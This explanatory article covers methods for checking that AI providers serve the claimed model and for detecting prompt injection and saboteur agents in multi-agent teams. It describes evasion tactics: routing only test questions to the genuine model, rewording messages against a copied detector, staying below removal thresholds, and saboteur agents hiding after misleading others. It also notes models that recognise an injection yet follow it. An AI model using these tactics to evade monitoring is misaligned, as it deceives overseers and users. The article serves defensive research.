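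The simplest test compares how often different answers occur. Suppose an auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10, and the promised model answers 7 in 60% of runs while a cheaper one answers 7 in 40%. The auditor asks 100 times and rejects the provider if fewer than 50 of the answers are 7. An honest provider fails this test about 2% of the time, and one that always uses the cheaper model passes about 3% of the time.

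Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the provider sends a fifth of its requests to the cheaper model, 7 comes up in 56% of runs, and the auditor needs about 2,500 questions to be as accurate as before.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) develops a test for relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The auditor records a reference fingerprint of the claimed model's answers and compares the relay's answers with it. The experiments use 16 models from 10 families and include cases where one model is replaced by another from the same family. They measure how well the test detects a complete replacement, identifies the model in use and estimates the share of requests sent to a different model.

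A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor that has the model's weights can avoid this by checking ordinary work, as Karvonen and colleagues do with their token comparison. Besides 4-bit compression, they tested a wrong seed, more random token choices and lower precision in the model's stored intermediate results. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and measured how detection improved with more tokens. The method accurately detected major deviations even when the provider and the auditor used different GPUs.

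### Fingerprints from inside the model

An auditor can learn more from activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. They change if the model, the text or the numerical precision changes. Storing them all would take a lot of space, so *TOPLOC* (2025) encodes only the largest ones, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the promised model over the same text and checks whether its activations match the encoded ones, allowing for ordinary rounding differences.

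At that rate, the 400,000 tokens in the contract job would need about 3.2 megabytes of fingerprints, compared with 6 gigabytes of Sable proofs. TOPLOC detected every altered model, prompt and precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The error rate may still be above zero, because an honest provider could pass 1,000 checks in a row even if the true false-alarm rate were as high as 0.3%.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on computers that outsiders contribute. Its checkers work up to 100 times faster than the providers generate text, because they process a finished text in one pass, while a provider generates it one token at a time. The contract job consists mostly of reading, which the provider can also do in one pass, so checkers would have a much smaller speed advantage there.

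A provider could pass an activation fingerprint check by writing the text with a small model, then running the promised model over it once to obtain genuine activations. INTELLECT-2's checkers therefore also examine how the provider chose its tokens, since text from a small model will often contain tokens that the promised model would have been unlikely to pick.

### How many jobs to check

Checking every job is often unnecessary. INTELLECT-2's checkers can test a random sample of batches, rewarding valid ones and penalising invalid ones. If a checker tests a share s of jobs and a cheat falsifies k of them, the checker misses them all with probability (1 − s)^k. It therefore catches the cheat with probability

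1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s = 0.05 and k = 10, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the cheat has a 40% chance of getting caught.

| Share of jobs checked | 1 false job | 10 false jobs | 50 false jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a cheating seller, the checker has to test 26% of jobs if ten are false, but only 3% if 100 are. Sampling therefore works best against a seller that cheats often. If the checker tests 5% of jobs, a seller that cheats until it is caught falsifies 20 jobs on average, so deterring it takes a $2,800 deposit.

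The formula assumes that a check always detects a false job. If it detects only 80% of them, checking 5% of jobs is equivalent to perfectly checking 4%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten false jobs falls to 34%. If 1% of checks on honest work raise a false alarm, an honest seller has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 jobs, so somebody should confirm a failed check before taking the seller's deposit.

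The checker should also choose which jobs to test only after the seller has delivered its work, so that the seller can't know which ones will be checked. A seller that cheats on its most valuable job still has a 95% chance of getting away with it, so the checker should test expensive jobs more often. An owner can also spread ten false jobs over ten identities. The chance of catching at least one false job remains 40%, but the owner may lose only one identity and its deposit.

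The buyer can also make random checks within a single job. If ten of the table's 100 rows are wrong and the buyer compares five random rows with the contracts, it has a 42% chance of finding an error. This is slightly higher than the formula gives because the buyer never picks the same row twice. Checking 25 rows raises the chance to 95%. Unlike a test of the model's identity, this check can find mistakes by the right model and false dates caused by a hidden instruction. But if an attacker changes only one row, checking 25 rows has a 25% chance of finding it.

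### Choosing a check for the threat

Which check is enough depends on who might cheat and what that party controls.

| Check | Enough against | Not enough against |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | An outsider who controls the server's software, if the firmware has no unpatched flaw | An owner who can open the server |
| Attestation with a cloud operator's endorsement | A seller that rents the server and wants to swap the model or read the contracts | A dishonest cloud operator |
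| Comparing answers to test questions | A provider that always uses a different model and doesn't recognise the test | Occasional substitution, unless the auditor asks thousands of questions |
| Token comparison or activation fingerprints | A provider that swaps or heavily compresses a model whose weights the auditor has | A provider whose model the auditor can't run |
| Random sampling of jobs | A seller that cheats on many jobs under one identity | A seller that cheats once |

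The buyer in the $200 job can tolerate some doubt about the model. Suppose the promised model gets 90% of tables right and the cheaper alternative gets 60%. The buyer gains an average of $80 with the first and loses $280 with the second. If x is the chance that the seller has swapped the model despite passing the check, the buyer expects to gain

80 − 360x

dollars, so hiring pays as long as x is below 22%. An endorsed attestation from a large cloud probably meets that standard. An attestation from a server in the seller's office may not.

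A full proof would reduce x almost to zero. At $4.40, it is worth buying if x would otherwise be above about 1.2%, provided the model's weights are public and the buyer can accept the delay. Secure hardware and spot checks can replace the proof for this job. They save little money, so the main reasons to prefer them are that they are faster, keep the contracts secret and work with models that Sable doesn't suit.

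## Can a model's attention patterns show which messages to trust?

Proofs, attestations and spot checks require cooperation from the seller or extra work by a checker. A buyer can also look for warning signs inside a language model as it reads the seller's message. Attention-based methods use numbers that the model computes anyway, but the buyer needs access to those numbers.

### How attention works

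A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head adds information to a token's vector from that token and the ones before it, in proportions set by the attention weights.

To set the weights, the head gives each available token a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose some.

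Heads can specialise, and *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) mentions some that continue sequences such as numbers or days. The paper studies the weights of the last input token because that token most directly influences what the model writes next. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its last token has 1,024 sets of weights.

Some systems also learn attention weights for combining several agents' answers, but the methods below use only the weights inside a single model.

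### Scoring a message with A-Trust

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, which scores the trustworthiness of messages between agents on six dimensions: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and writing quality. The dimensions are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation.

The dataset built to train A-Trust contains over 20,000 messages, each either clean or intended to fail on exactly one dimension. The false and biased messages come from existing collections. GPT-4o wrote the other failing messages, including a reply to a problem about apples that talks about honey and butterflies instead. Each message comes with a description of the receiving agent's role and task.

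A-Trust scores a new message in four steps:

1. A language model reads the context and then the message. For each head in each layer, A-Trust takes the weights that the last token gives to the message's tokens and computes their geometric mean. For two tokens with weights of 0.04 and 0.01, this is √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02.
2. It averages the results for heads with the same number across all layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 32 numbers, a₁ to a₃₂.
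3. It puts these numbers into six logistic regressions, one per dimension. Each regression has its own coefficients, b and w₁ to w₃₂, and estimates the probability that the message fails on its dimension as 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁a₁ + … + w₃₂a₃₂.
4. It compares each probability with a threshold and rejects the message if any of them is too high.

He and colleagues trained each regression on 1,500 messages that fail on its dimension and 1,500 other messages. They found that failing messages generally receive more attention than clean ones, and that some heads react to particular failures. For example, head 2 often gives high weights to irrelevant messages, and head 27 to badly written ones.

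The averaging in step 2 probably loses information. Head 2 in one layer has no special connection to head 2 in another, so the average mixes unrelated heads. Keeping all 1,024 numbers would avoid this, but the regressions would need more training data.

He and colleagues chose thresholds that maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Dimension | Threshold | Failing messages flagged | Other messages flagged |
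|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 98% | 9% |
| Language quality | 0.70 | 95% | 6% |
| Logical consistency | 0.60 | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 0.35 | 93% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 0.56 | 91% | 33% |

The table doesn't give a false-alarm rate for clean messages, because the "other messages" in its last column include messages that fail on other dimensions. An irrelevant message that the clarity check also flags counts as a false alarm for clarity, although A-Trust is right to reject it. Multiplying the chances of passing each check would imply that A-Trust rejects 54% of clean messages, but that figure is unreliable because the inputs include these correct rejections.

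The factual check is much weaker than the others and wrongly flags a third of the messages that contain no factual error. He and colleagues suggest the reason may be that the model doesn't know the relevant facts. They therefore use two thresholds for this check and send any message that scores between them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which verifies it with a Google search. Some of A-Trust's success in the tests may come from web search rather than attention.

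### Tests on teams of agents

He and colleagues tested A-Trust on teams of agents that solve problems by exchanging messages. Each team was a chain of four agents, a group of four that could all message one another, or a tree in which two parent agents each had two agents below them. In the main tests, both the agents and A-Trust ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were physics questions, maths problems, programming exercises and multi-step reasoning questions.

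The team faced four attacks. AiTM intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them to make the team refuse the task. AutoTransform changes an agent's instructions so that the agent makes subtle errors, AutoInject inserts errors into an agent's output, and NetSafe injects misinformation.

A-Trust flagged between 77% and 90% of the bad messages. On tasks that the team solved correctly without an attack, it flagged 7% to 10% of messages. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods, one that flags messages whose wording is improbable according to the model and one that has GPT-4o rate each message. These caught only 43% to 68% of the bad messages. The improbability method also raised fewer false alarms (2% to 6%), so lowering its threshold would have narrowed the gap.

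With all four agents connected, the results on physics questions were:

| Attack | What the percentages measure | Without A-Trust | With A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiTM | Tasks refused | 94.6% | 23.5% |
| AutoTransform | Wrong answers | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| AutoInject | Wrong answers | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| NetSafe | Wrong answers | 63.9% | 46.8% |
| None | Wrong answers | 39.6% | 42.6% |

The team gets many questions wrong without any attack, so AutoTransform accounts for only about 29 percentage points of the 47.9% error rate. A-Trust removes about 20 of those 29 points.

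The last row shows the effect of false alarms. When there is no attack, A-Trust raises errors by more than two percentage points in six of the twelve combinations of task and network, which contradicts He and colleagues' statement that it lowers accuracy by less than 2%. The largest increase is on programming exercises with all agents connected, from 28.7% to 32.8%.

A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o while Llama-3.1-8B was still used to screen their messages. It flagged 79% to 89% of the bad messages, and AiTM's success rate on physics questions fell from 89.7% to 15.9%. A buyer that rents a closed model normally can't see its attention weights, but it can run a small open model alongside it to screen messages.

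When the researchers compromised three of the four connected agents, A-Trust still flagged 75% to 84% of the bad messages. They write that AiTM's success rate stayed below 25%, but their results show 28.4% on physics questions and 27.5% on maths problems. False alarms on physics questions also rose, from 9.6% with one compromised agent to 14.8% with three.

Scoring with A-Trust took an average of 0.41 seconds, compared with nearly 12 seconds for asking GPT-4o. The improbability score took only 0.05 seconds but was less accurate.

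### What a flag tells the buyer

A detection rate is the chance that a bad message gets flagged. The buyer needs to know the reverse, the chance that a flagged message is bad, and this also depends on how common bad messages are. If a share b of messages are bad, and the detector flags a share d of the bad ones and f of the good ones, Bayes' rule gives

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 10% of messages are bad, and A-Trust flags 80% of the bad messages and 8% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 80 of the 100 bad ones and 72 of the 900 good ones. About 53% of the flagged messages (80 of 152) would be bad, compared with 2.4% of the messages that pass (20 of 848).

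| Bad messages overall | Bad messages among those flagged | Bad messages among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 53% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 91% | 18% |

If bad messages are rare, most flags are false alarms, so discarding every flagged message would throw away mostly good ones. The buyer could instead send flagged messages for a closer check. In the 10% case, that means 152 checks rather than 1,000, although 20 bad messages still get through.

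In the $200 job, the message is the finished table, so A-Trust can help the buyer decide whether to use the table, but not whether to hire the seller. With an estimated p of 4/5, the buyer loses an average of $40 per job if it uses every table. Discarding a table would limit the loss to the fee. If A-Trust flagged 80% of wrong tables and 8% of correct ones, and the buyer discarded every flagged table, the buyer would gain an average of $62 per job. If A-Trust flagged only 20% of wrong tables and still 8% of correct ones, the buyer would lose an average of $34.

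The lower detection rate may be more realistic here. A table that gives 30 days instead of 60 can be clear, relevant, unbiased and well written, and a Google search won't find the terms of a private contract. He and colleagues acknowledge that A-Trust is most reliable when a message has an obvious fault, and less reliable when a false message closely resembles a good one. They expect these messages to do limited damage, but one wrong payment date can be expensive.

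### Agents that stay below the removal threshold

He and colleagues also keep a record of each agent's scores and flags. If A-Trust flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over its last 20 queries, the system removes the agent. In the tests, this rule caught every compromised agent and removed no honest ones. With all agents connected, it reduced AiTM's success rate on physics questions from 23.5% to 1.4%, but barely changed the error rate under the other attacks.

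The rule works only against agents that misbehave almost constantly. If A-Trust flags 85% of bad messages and 8% of good ones, and a share b of an agent's messages are bad, it flags an average share of

0.85b + 0.08(1 − b).

This exceeds 80% only if b is above about 0.94. An agent could therefore send bad messages 93% of the time and stay below the removal threshold on average. Even with a perfect detector, 16 bad messages out of 20 would not trigger removal.

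A-Trust still exposes persistent attackers because the number of bad messages it detects varies by chance. If an agent sends one message per query, all of them bad, and A-Trust detects 80% of them, the agent has a 41% chance of exceeding the limit in any batch of 20 and will almost certainly exceed it over hundreds of queries. An agent that sends bad messages half the time has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance per batch, even if A-Trust detects 85% of them.

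He and colleagues argue that the record would also expose an agent that behaves well at first and then sends a short burst of bad messages. But ten bad messages out of 20 are too few to trigger removal. In most batches, a limit of 40% would catch an agent that misbehaves half the time. An honest agent would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of removal per batch if false alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent with an unusual writing style may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

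### Does attention explain what a model does?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with another measure of importance, the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They also found that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions.

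Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They too found alternative weights, but these performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the weights a model learns contain real information. They tested recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

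The weights may also be of little use to people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention weights agree well with other measures of importance. After experiments with human participants, they still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) doubts that the debate will end soon.

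One difficulty is that the attention weight is only part of a token's contribution. The head multiplies the weight by a second set of numbers, the token's value vector, so a token with a smaller weight can have a larger effect. In a simplified case with one number per token, a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contribute 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contribute 0.4.

A-Trust avoids much of this dispute because it uses attention to predict whether a message is bad, not to explain the model's output. It only needs attention to differ reliably between good and bad messages. He et al. report a very strong statistical relationship between attention values and factual errors, but a factor unrelated to trust, such as message length, can produce such a relationship.

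One of their sample messages with a factual error is "Kim Jong-il is alive," while their sample clean message explains natural selection in about 140 words. Because attention weights add up to 1, each token in a short message tends to get a larger weight. If a head gives 30% of its weight to the message, the average per token is 6% for a five-token message and 0.17% for a 180-token message.

The factual check may therefore partly measure length. Two examples are too few to show how common this pattern is. A-Trust also caught attacks that were not in its training data, so it has probably learned more than length. A test with true and false messages of equal length would help settle the question.

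### Detecting prompt injection

Hung and colleagues' Attention Tracker is designed specifically to detect prompt injection. It measures attention to the model's own instruction, not to the other agent's message as A-Trust does. Hung and colleagues found that when an injection tells a model to do something else, some attention heads shift weight from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect.

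To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made a second version of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if its average attention to the instruction on the normal sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the altered ones, plus four standard deviations. For example, a head with averages of 0.60 and 0.20 qualifies if both standard deviations are 0.04, because 0.44 is above 0.36, but not if they are 0.06.

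On Llama-3-8B, roughly three heads qualify, about 0.3% of the total. For each new input, Attention Tracker averages these heads' attention to the instruction and flags the input if the average is too low.

Hung and colleagues measured Attention Tracker's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Attention Tracker reached 0.97 or higher on both datasets with all five models tested. Using every attention head on Llama-3-8B instead of the selected few reduced the AUROC on one dataset from 0.99 to 0.82.

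Later detectors use more information. *AlignSentinel* (2026) criticises Attention Tracker for averaging attention from only a few heads and relying on a threshold that may not suit other inputs. It instead trains a classifier on attention from all heads and layers. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) examines individual input tokens and learns which heads and which words of the model's response matter most. *RouteGuard* (2026) looks for malicious instructions in agent skills by combining attention with the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers.

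*AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to work out which text led to a particular output. If the contract seller returned a false table, an arbiter with access to the seller's model might use such a method to find a hidden instruction in one of the contracts.

### Retests with working agents

The closest thing to a replication of A-Trust is an independent retest of Attention Tracker. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran Attention Tracker on the dataset of short prompts that Hung and colleagues had used, and on three datasets that resemble agents' work. They also developed AttnDA, a classifier that uses every attention head and gives more weight to those that best separate attacks from clean inputs.

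The table shows AUROC averaged over five models. The first two columns use artificial training examples like those of Hung and colleagues, and the last uses training examples from the same dataset as the test examples.

| Test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA, artificial examples | AttnDA, matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Bank and workplace-chat tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
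| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, where the injection sits inside long, structured data that the agent retrieves, Attention Tracker does little better than guessing. For one small model, Kawasaki and Lee found that 42% of heads attended more, not less, to the user's instruction during an attack. AttnDA can use these heads, which Attention Tracker ignores. But when trained on any of the other datasets, AttnDA reached at most 0.65 on AgentDojo.

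The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers also don't know how well the results apply to teams of agents. But the test weakens the case for training a detector on artificial messages and using it unchanged elsewhere, as A-Trust does. A buyer would probably need examples of good and bad contract tables to train A-Trust for the $200 job.

Storing attention weights can also take a lot of memory. In one test by Kawasaki and Lee, storing them raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. The software kept the weights between all pairs of tokens, so doubling the input length would roughly quadruple the additional memory. Keeping only the last token's weights would avoid most of the increase.

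### Noticing an attack and following it

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detectors on two newer models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. They then separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it didn't. The contrast is clearest between Attention Tracker and PIShield, which uses the hidden state of the last token:

| Detector and model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
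|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 26B | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that Attention Tracker responds to untrusted text that is shaping the model's answer, while PIShield responds to any injection, which may be so obvious that the model ignores it. They caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also contribute to the results. They adapted the methods to a common format, so their figures can't be used to rank the original versions.

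To avoid acting on a hidden instruction, the buyer needs to detect attacks that are about to succeed. A failed attack is also informative when the buyer decides whether to hire the seller again, because it suggests that the seller is hostile or compromised.

*BASIS* (2026) trains one attention-based classifier to detect injections and another to predict which will succeed. According to Gupta and Tembey, the first separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly on six models, but had an AUROC of only 0.71 for predicting which attacks would succeed. The second reached 0.95 on that task.

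A model can also recognise an attack and still go along with it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on hidden states can detect exposure to an injection with an AUROC above 0.90, even for unfamiliar attacks. According to Gupta and Tembey, the same work also found that in 47% of 634 cases where such a classifier correctly detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A buyer therefore can't rely on its model to refuse a malicious message that it has recognised.

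Hidden states can reveal compromised agents as well as bad messages. AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present in *When Agents Go Rogue*, averages the hidden states of agents known to be working normally, then flags any agent whose state differs too much from that average. It achieved F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.94. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of compromised agents detected with the share of flags that are correct. Xu and colleagues mention A-Trust but do not test AcMAS against it.

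AcMAS reads the hidden states of the agent under suspicion. A company can do this with its own agents, but the buyer has no access to the hidden states of a seller agent run by a stranger. A-Trust needs only the seller's message, so in this respect it suits the $200 job better.

### Attackers who know the detector

He and colleagues discuss attacks designed to evade A-Trust but do not test any. They argue that an attacker would have to adjust its messages repeatedly using A-Trust's scores, which outsiders can't see. But anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B, and He and colleagues have published their code and dataset. A dishonest seller could build its own copy of A-Trust and reword a message until the message passes. Hung and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed for defended systems got past many defences.

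A buyer could make the seller's copy less accurate by keeping its choice of model secret and training the regressions on its own messages. But the seller could still learn from the buyer's reactions, for example by noting which tables the buyer accepts and which it sends back.

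## How should an agent combine answers from peers when some are bad?

A-Trust scores one message at a time. A buyer can also ask several agents the same question and compare their answers. Suppose the seller's table lists a 30-day payment term for one supplier, and the buyer asks five reviewer agents whether the contract has the same term. Each answers yes or no, and the buyer has to combine the five answers into one.

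### Counting votes

If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%. These add up to a 94% chance that the majority is right.

Now suppose that two of the five always give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then right only if the other three are all right, which happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. That is barely better than the 48% from asking one of the five at random.

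Adding honest reviewers helps. With 13 honest reviewers and two liars, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if the share of liars stays the same, a larger group helps only below a certain limit. When a share b of a large group lies and the rest are right with probability p, the right answer wins if (1 − b)p is more than a half, which means

b < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit on the share of liars is 37.5% for p = 0.8 and only 17% for p = 0.6. Two liars in five is 40%, just over the limit for p = 0.8, so a group of 100 with 40 liars would do even worse than the group of five, and its majority would be right only about a fifth of the time. Where identities are easy to create, one owner can supply that many liars.

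### Weighting votes by accuracy

Some reviewers are more accurate than others, and their votes should count for more. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that mistakes are independent, and that each reviewer is as accurate on one answer as on the other. A reviewer with accuracy p says yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and its no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

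ln(p / (1 − p))

and the buyer picks the side with the larger total. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weight for groups of language models.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

One reviewer with an accuracy of 0.95 narrowly outvotes two at 0.8, and has a 54% chance of being right when both disagree with it. Three at 0.8 outvote it. A reviewer that is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so a "no" from it counts as evidence for "yes".

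*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that adding up weights also works for questions with more than two possible answers, assuming a reviewer's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. With K options, the weight is ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). A reviewer that picks the right one of four payment terms 40% of the time gets a positive weight of 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

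No other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes, but only if the buyer knows each reviewer's accuracy, p. Suppose a liar has collected 98 good reports on small jobs. The beta formula puts its accuracy at 0.99, so its vote weighs 4.60, more than the votes of three honest reviewers at 0.8 combined. If the buyer asks this liar and four honest reviewers, and the liar gives a false answer, all four must be right to outvote it, which happens 41% of the time. With equal votes, the buyer would get the right answer 82% of the time.

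The buyer can limit this damage by never assuming an accuracy above 0.9. The liar's vote then weighs at most 2.20, three right answers out of four are enough again, and the buyer is back at 82%. But the buyer then gives too little weight to a reviewer that is right 99% of the time.

### When peers make the same mistakes

Reviewers that run on the same base model can all fail together. Suppose 10% of contracts contain a clause that this model always misreads. On the other 90%, each reviewer is right eight times in nine, independently of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A majority vote of five such reviewers is right 89% of the time, compared with 94% if all their errors were independent, and adding more reviewers cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

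*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the effect through the variance of the share of right answers. For N agents with an average correlation of ρ between them, this is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

When the agents' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average answer shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred agents has about the same variance as the average of two independent ones.

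Tests of real models show that their errors are strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. A buyer with a checked record of each model's accuracy could at least have followed the best one.

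*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of such cases. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so the five best models don't provide five independent answers.

### Weights that agents learn

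Agents can also learn how much to rely on one another. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents practises a task many times, and training adjusts their software to earn more reward. In *TarMAC* (2018), an early design, attention weights determine how much each incoming message counts.

Every sender j attaches a key, kⱼ, to its message, vⱼ. The key is a short list of numbers describing what the message is about and has nothing to do with cryptographic keys. Each receiver i computes a query, qᵢ, that represents what it needs. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the calculation. The receiver multiplies its query by each key and turns the scores into weights as a transformer does:

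αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

It then adds up the messages in those proportions, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. An older design, CommNet, gives every message the same weight.

In one TarMAC test, an agent searching for something blue started attending to a teammate when the teammate passed a blue object. The teammate's message probably contained the location, because the agent later went there. Attention helped more as the tasks became harder. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparing every query with every key takes a lot of computation.

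These weights measure relevance, and the sender writes the key. Suppose the receiver's query is (2, 0), and two honest agents send the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 0, so the first message gets 88% of the weight. If a hostile agent then sends the key (3, 0), its score is 6 and its message gets 98% of the total weight. A team that has trained only with cooperative members has had no reason to learn to distrust such a key, because a strong match always meant a useful message during training. Training with hostile members might teach it to, but would not in itself guarantee protection against attacks the team hadn't met.

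If more than half of the evaluators scoring an answer are honest, the median score, which Xiong and colleagues recommend using for ratings, can't fall outside the range of the honest scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) extends this idea to scores with several parts by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. Its evaluators score every agent's answer at once because voting on one leader's answer at a time can approve a mediocre one. However, if the honest evaluators share a misconception, the median will reproduce it.

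### Credibility scores in a team

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every member of a language-model team a score that starts at 0.5 and changes after each question. A coordinator uses the scores to weight the members' answers. A judge then rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1, and each member's score is multiplied by

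1 + η × contribution × r

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.2, a member that contributed 0.6 to a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.44, and one that contributed 0.05 drops only to 0.495.

The system has two ways of measuring a member's contribution. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages how much the reward changes when the member's answer is added to each possible combination of the others' answers. The number of combinations grows from 32 with five members to over a million with 20. If the members talk to one another, their answers also depend on who is present, so the system instead uses a language model to estimate contributions from the conversation.

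If software applies the published formula literally with Shapley values, a member that lowers the reward gains score when the team fails. Its contribution and r are then both negative, so their product is positive. The version with a language model as judge avoids this if its contribution scores are never negative.

In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. With random links between agents, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5% on school maths problems. The accuracy of a Llama 3.2 team linked in a chain rose from 23% to 43%. The paper describes the gains as consistent, but in its results a Mistral team dropped 7 points on open research questions.

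On the school maths problems, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scores, even when three of the five agents were saboteurs. Some saboteurs had switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest agents persuaded them, or that they switched to hide after misleading others. A saboteur with a fixed purpose and a better model would probably be harder to persuade.

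The system can cope with a dishonest majority because it relies on a judge outside the group. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. They point out that if the judge is good enough to assess the work, it might be better to have the judge do the work itself. The buyer has the same problem, since a judge has to read the contract to reliably tell whether a payment term is right.

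### Checking the record and the current answer

A saboteur can earn a high credibility score and then start lying. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines each agent's past record with a check of its current answer. The check measures how far other agents agree with the answer, uses a small language model to judge whether it is right, and searches for signs of manipulation. MiniRep also limits the total influence of agents that share a base model, so ten copies of one model can't outvote everyone else.

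The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks from each of three datasets. They compared MiniRep against equal voting and several reputation systems, including the beta formula and EigenTrust. The table shows MiniRep's average accuracy, with that of the best alternative in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 66.8% (59.3%) | 62.0% (54.4%) |
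| Programming | 77.8% (79.5%) | 78.2% (77.9%) |
| Recognising emotions in text | 21.8% (21.5%) | 21.2% (19.6%) |

MiniRep's gain in maths is large, but its lead in programming under attack is only 0.2 points. In eight programming tests where attackers first built up a good record, MiniRep beat the best competitor five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, so chance could explain the wins. Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

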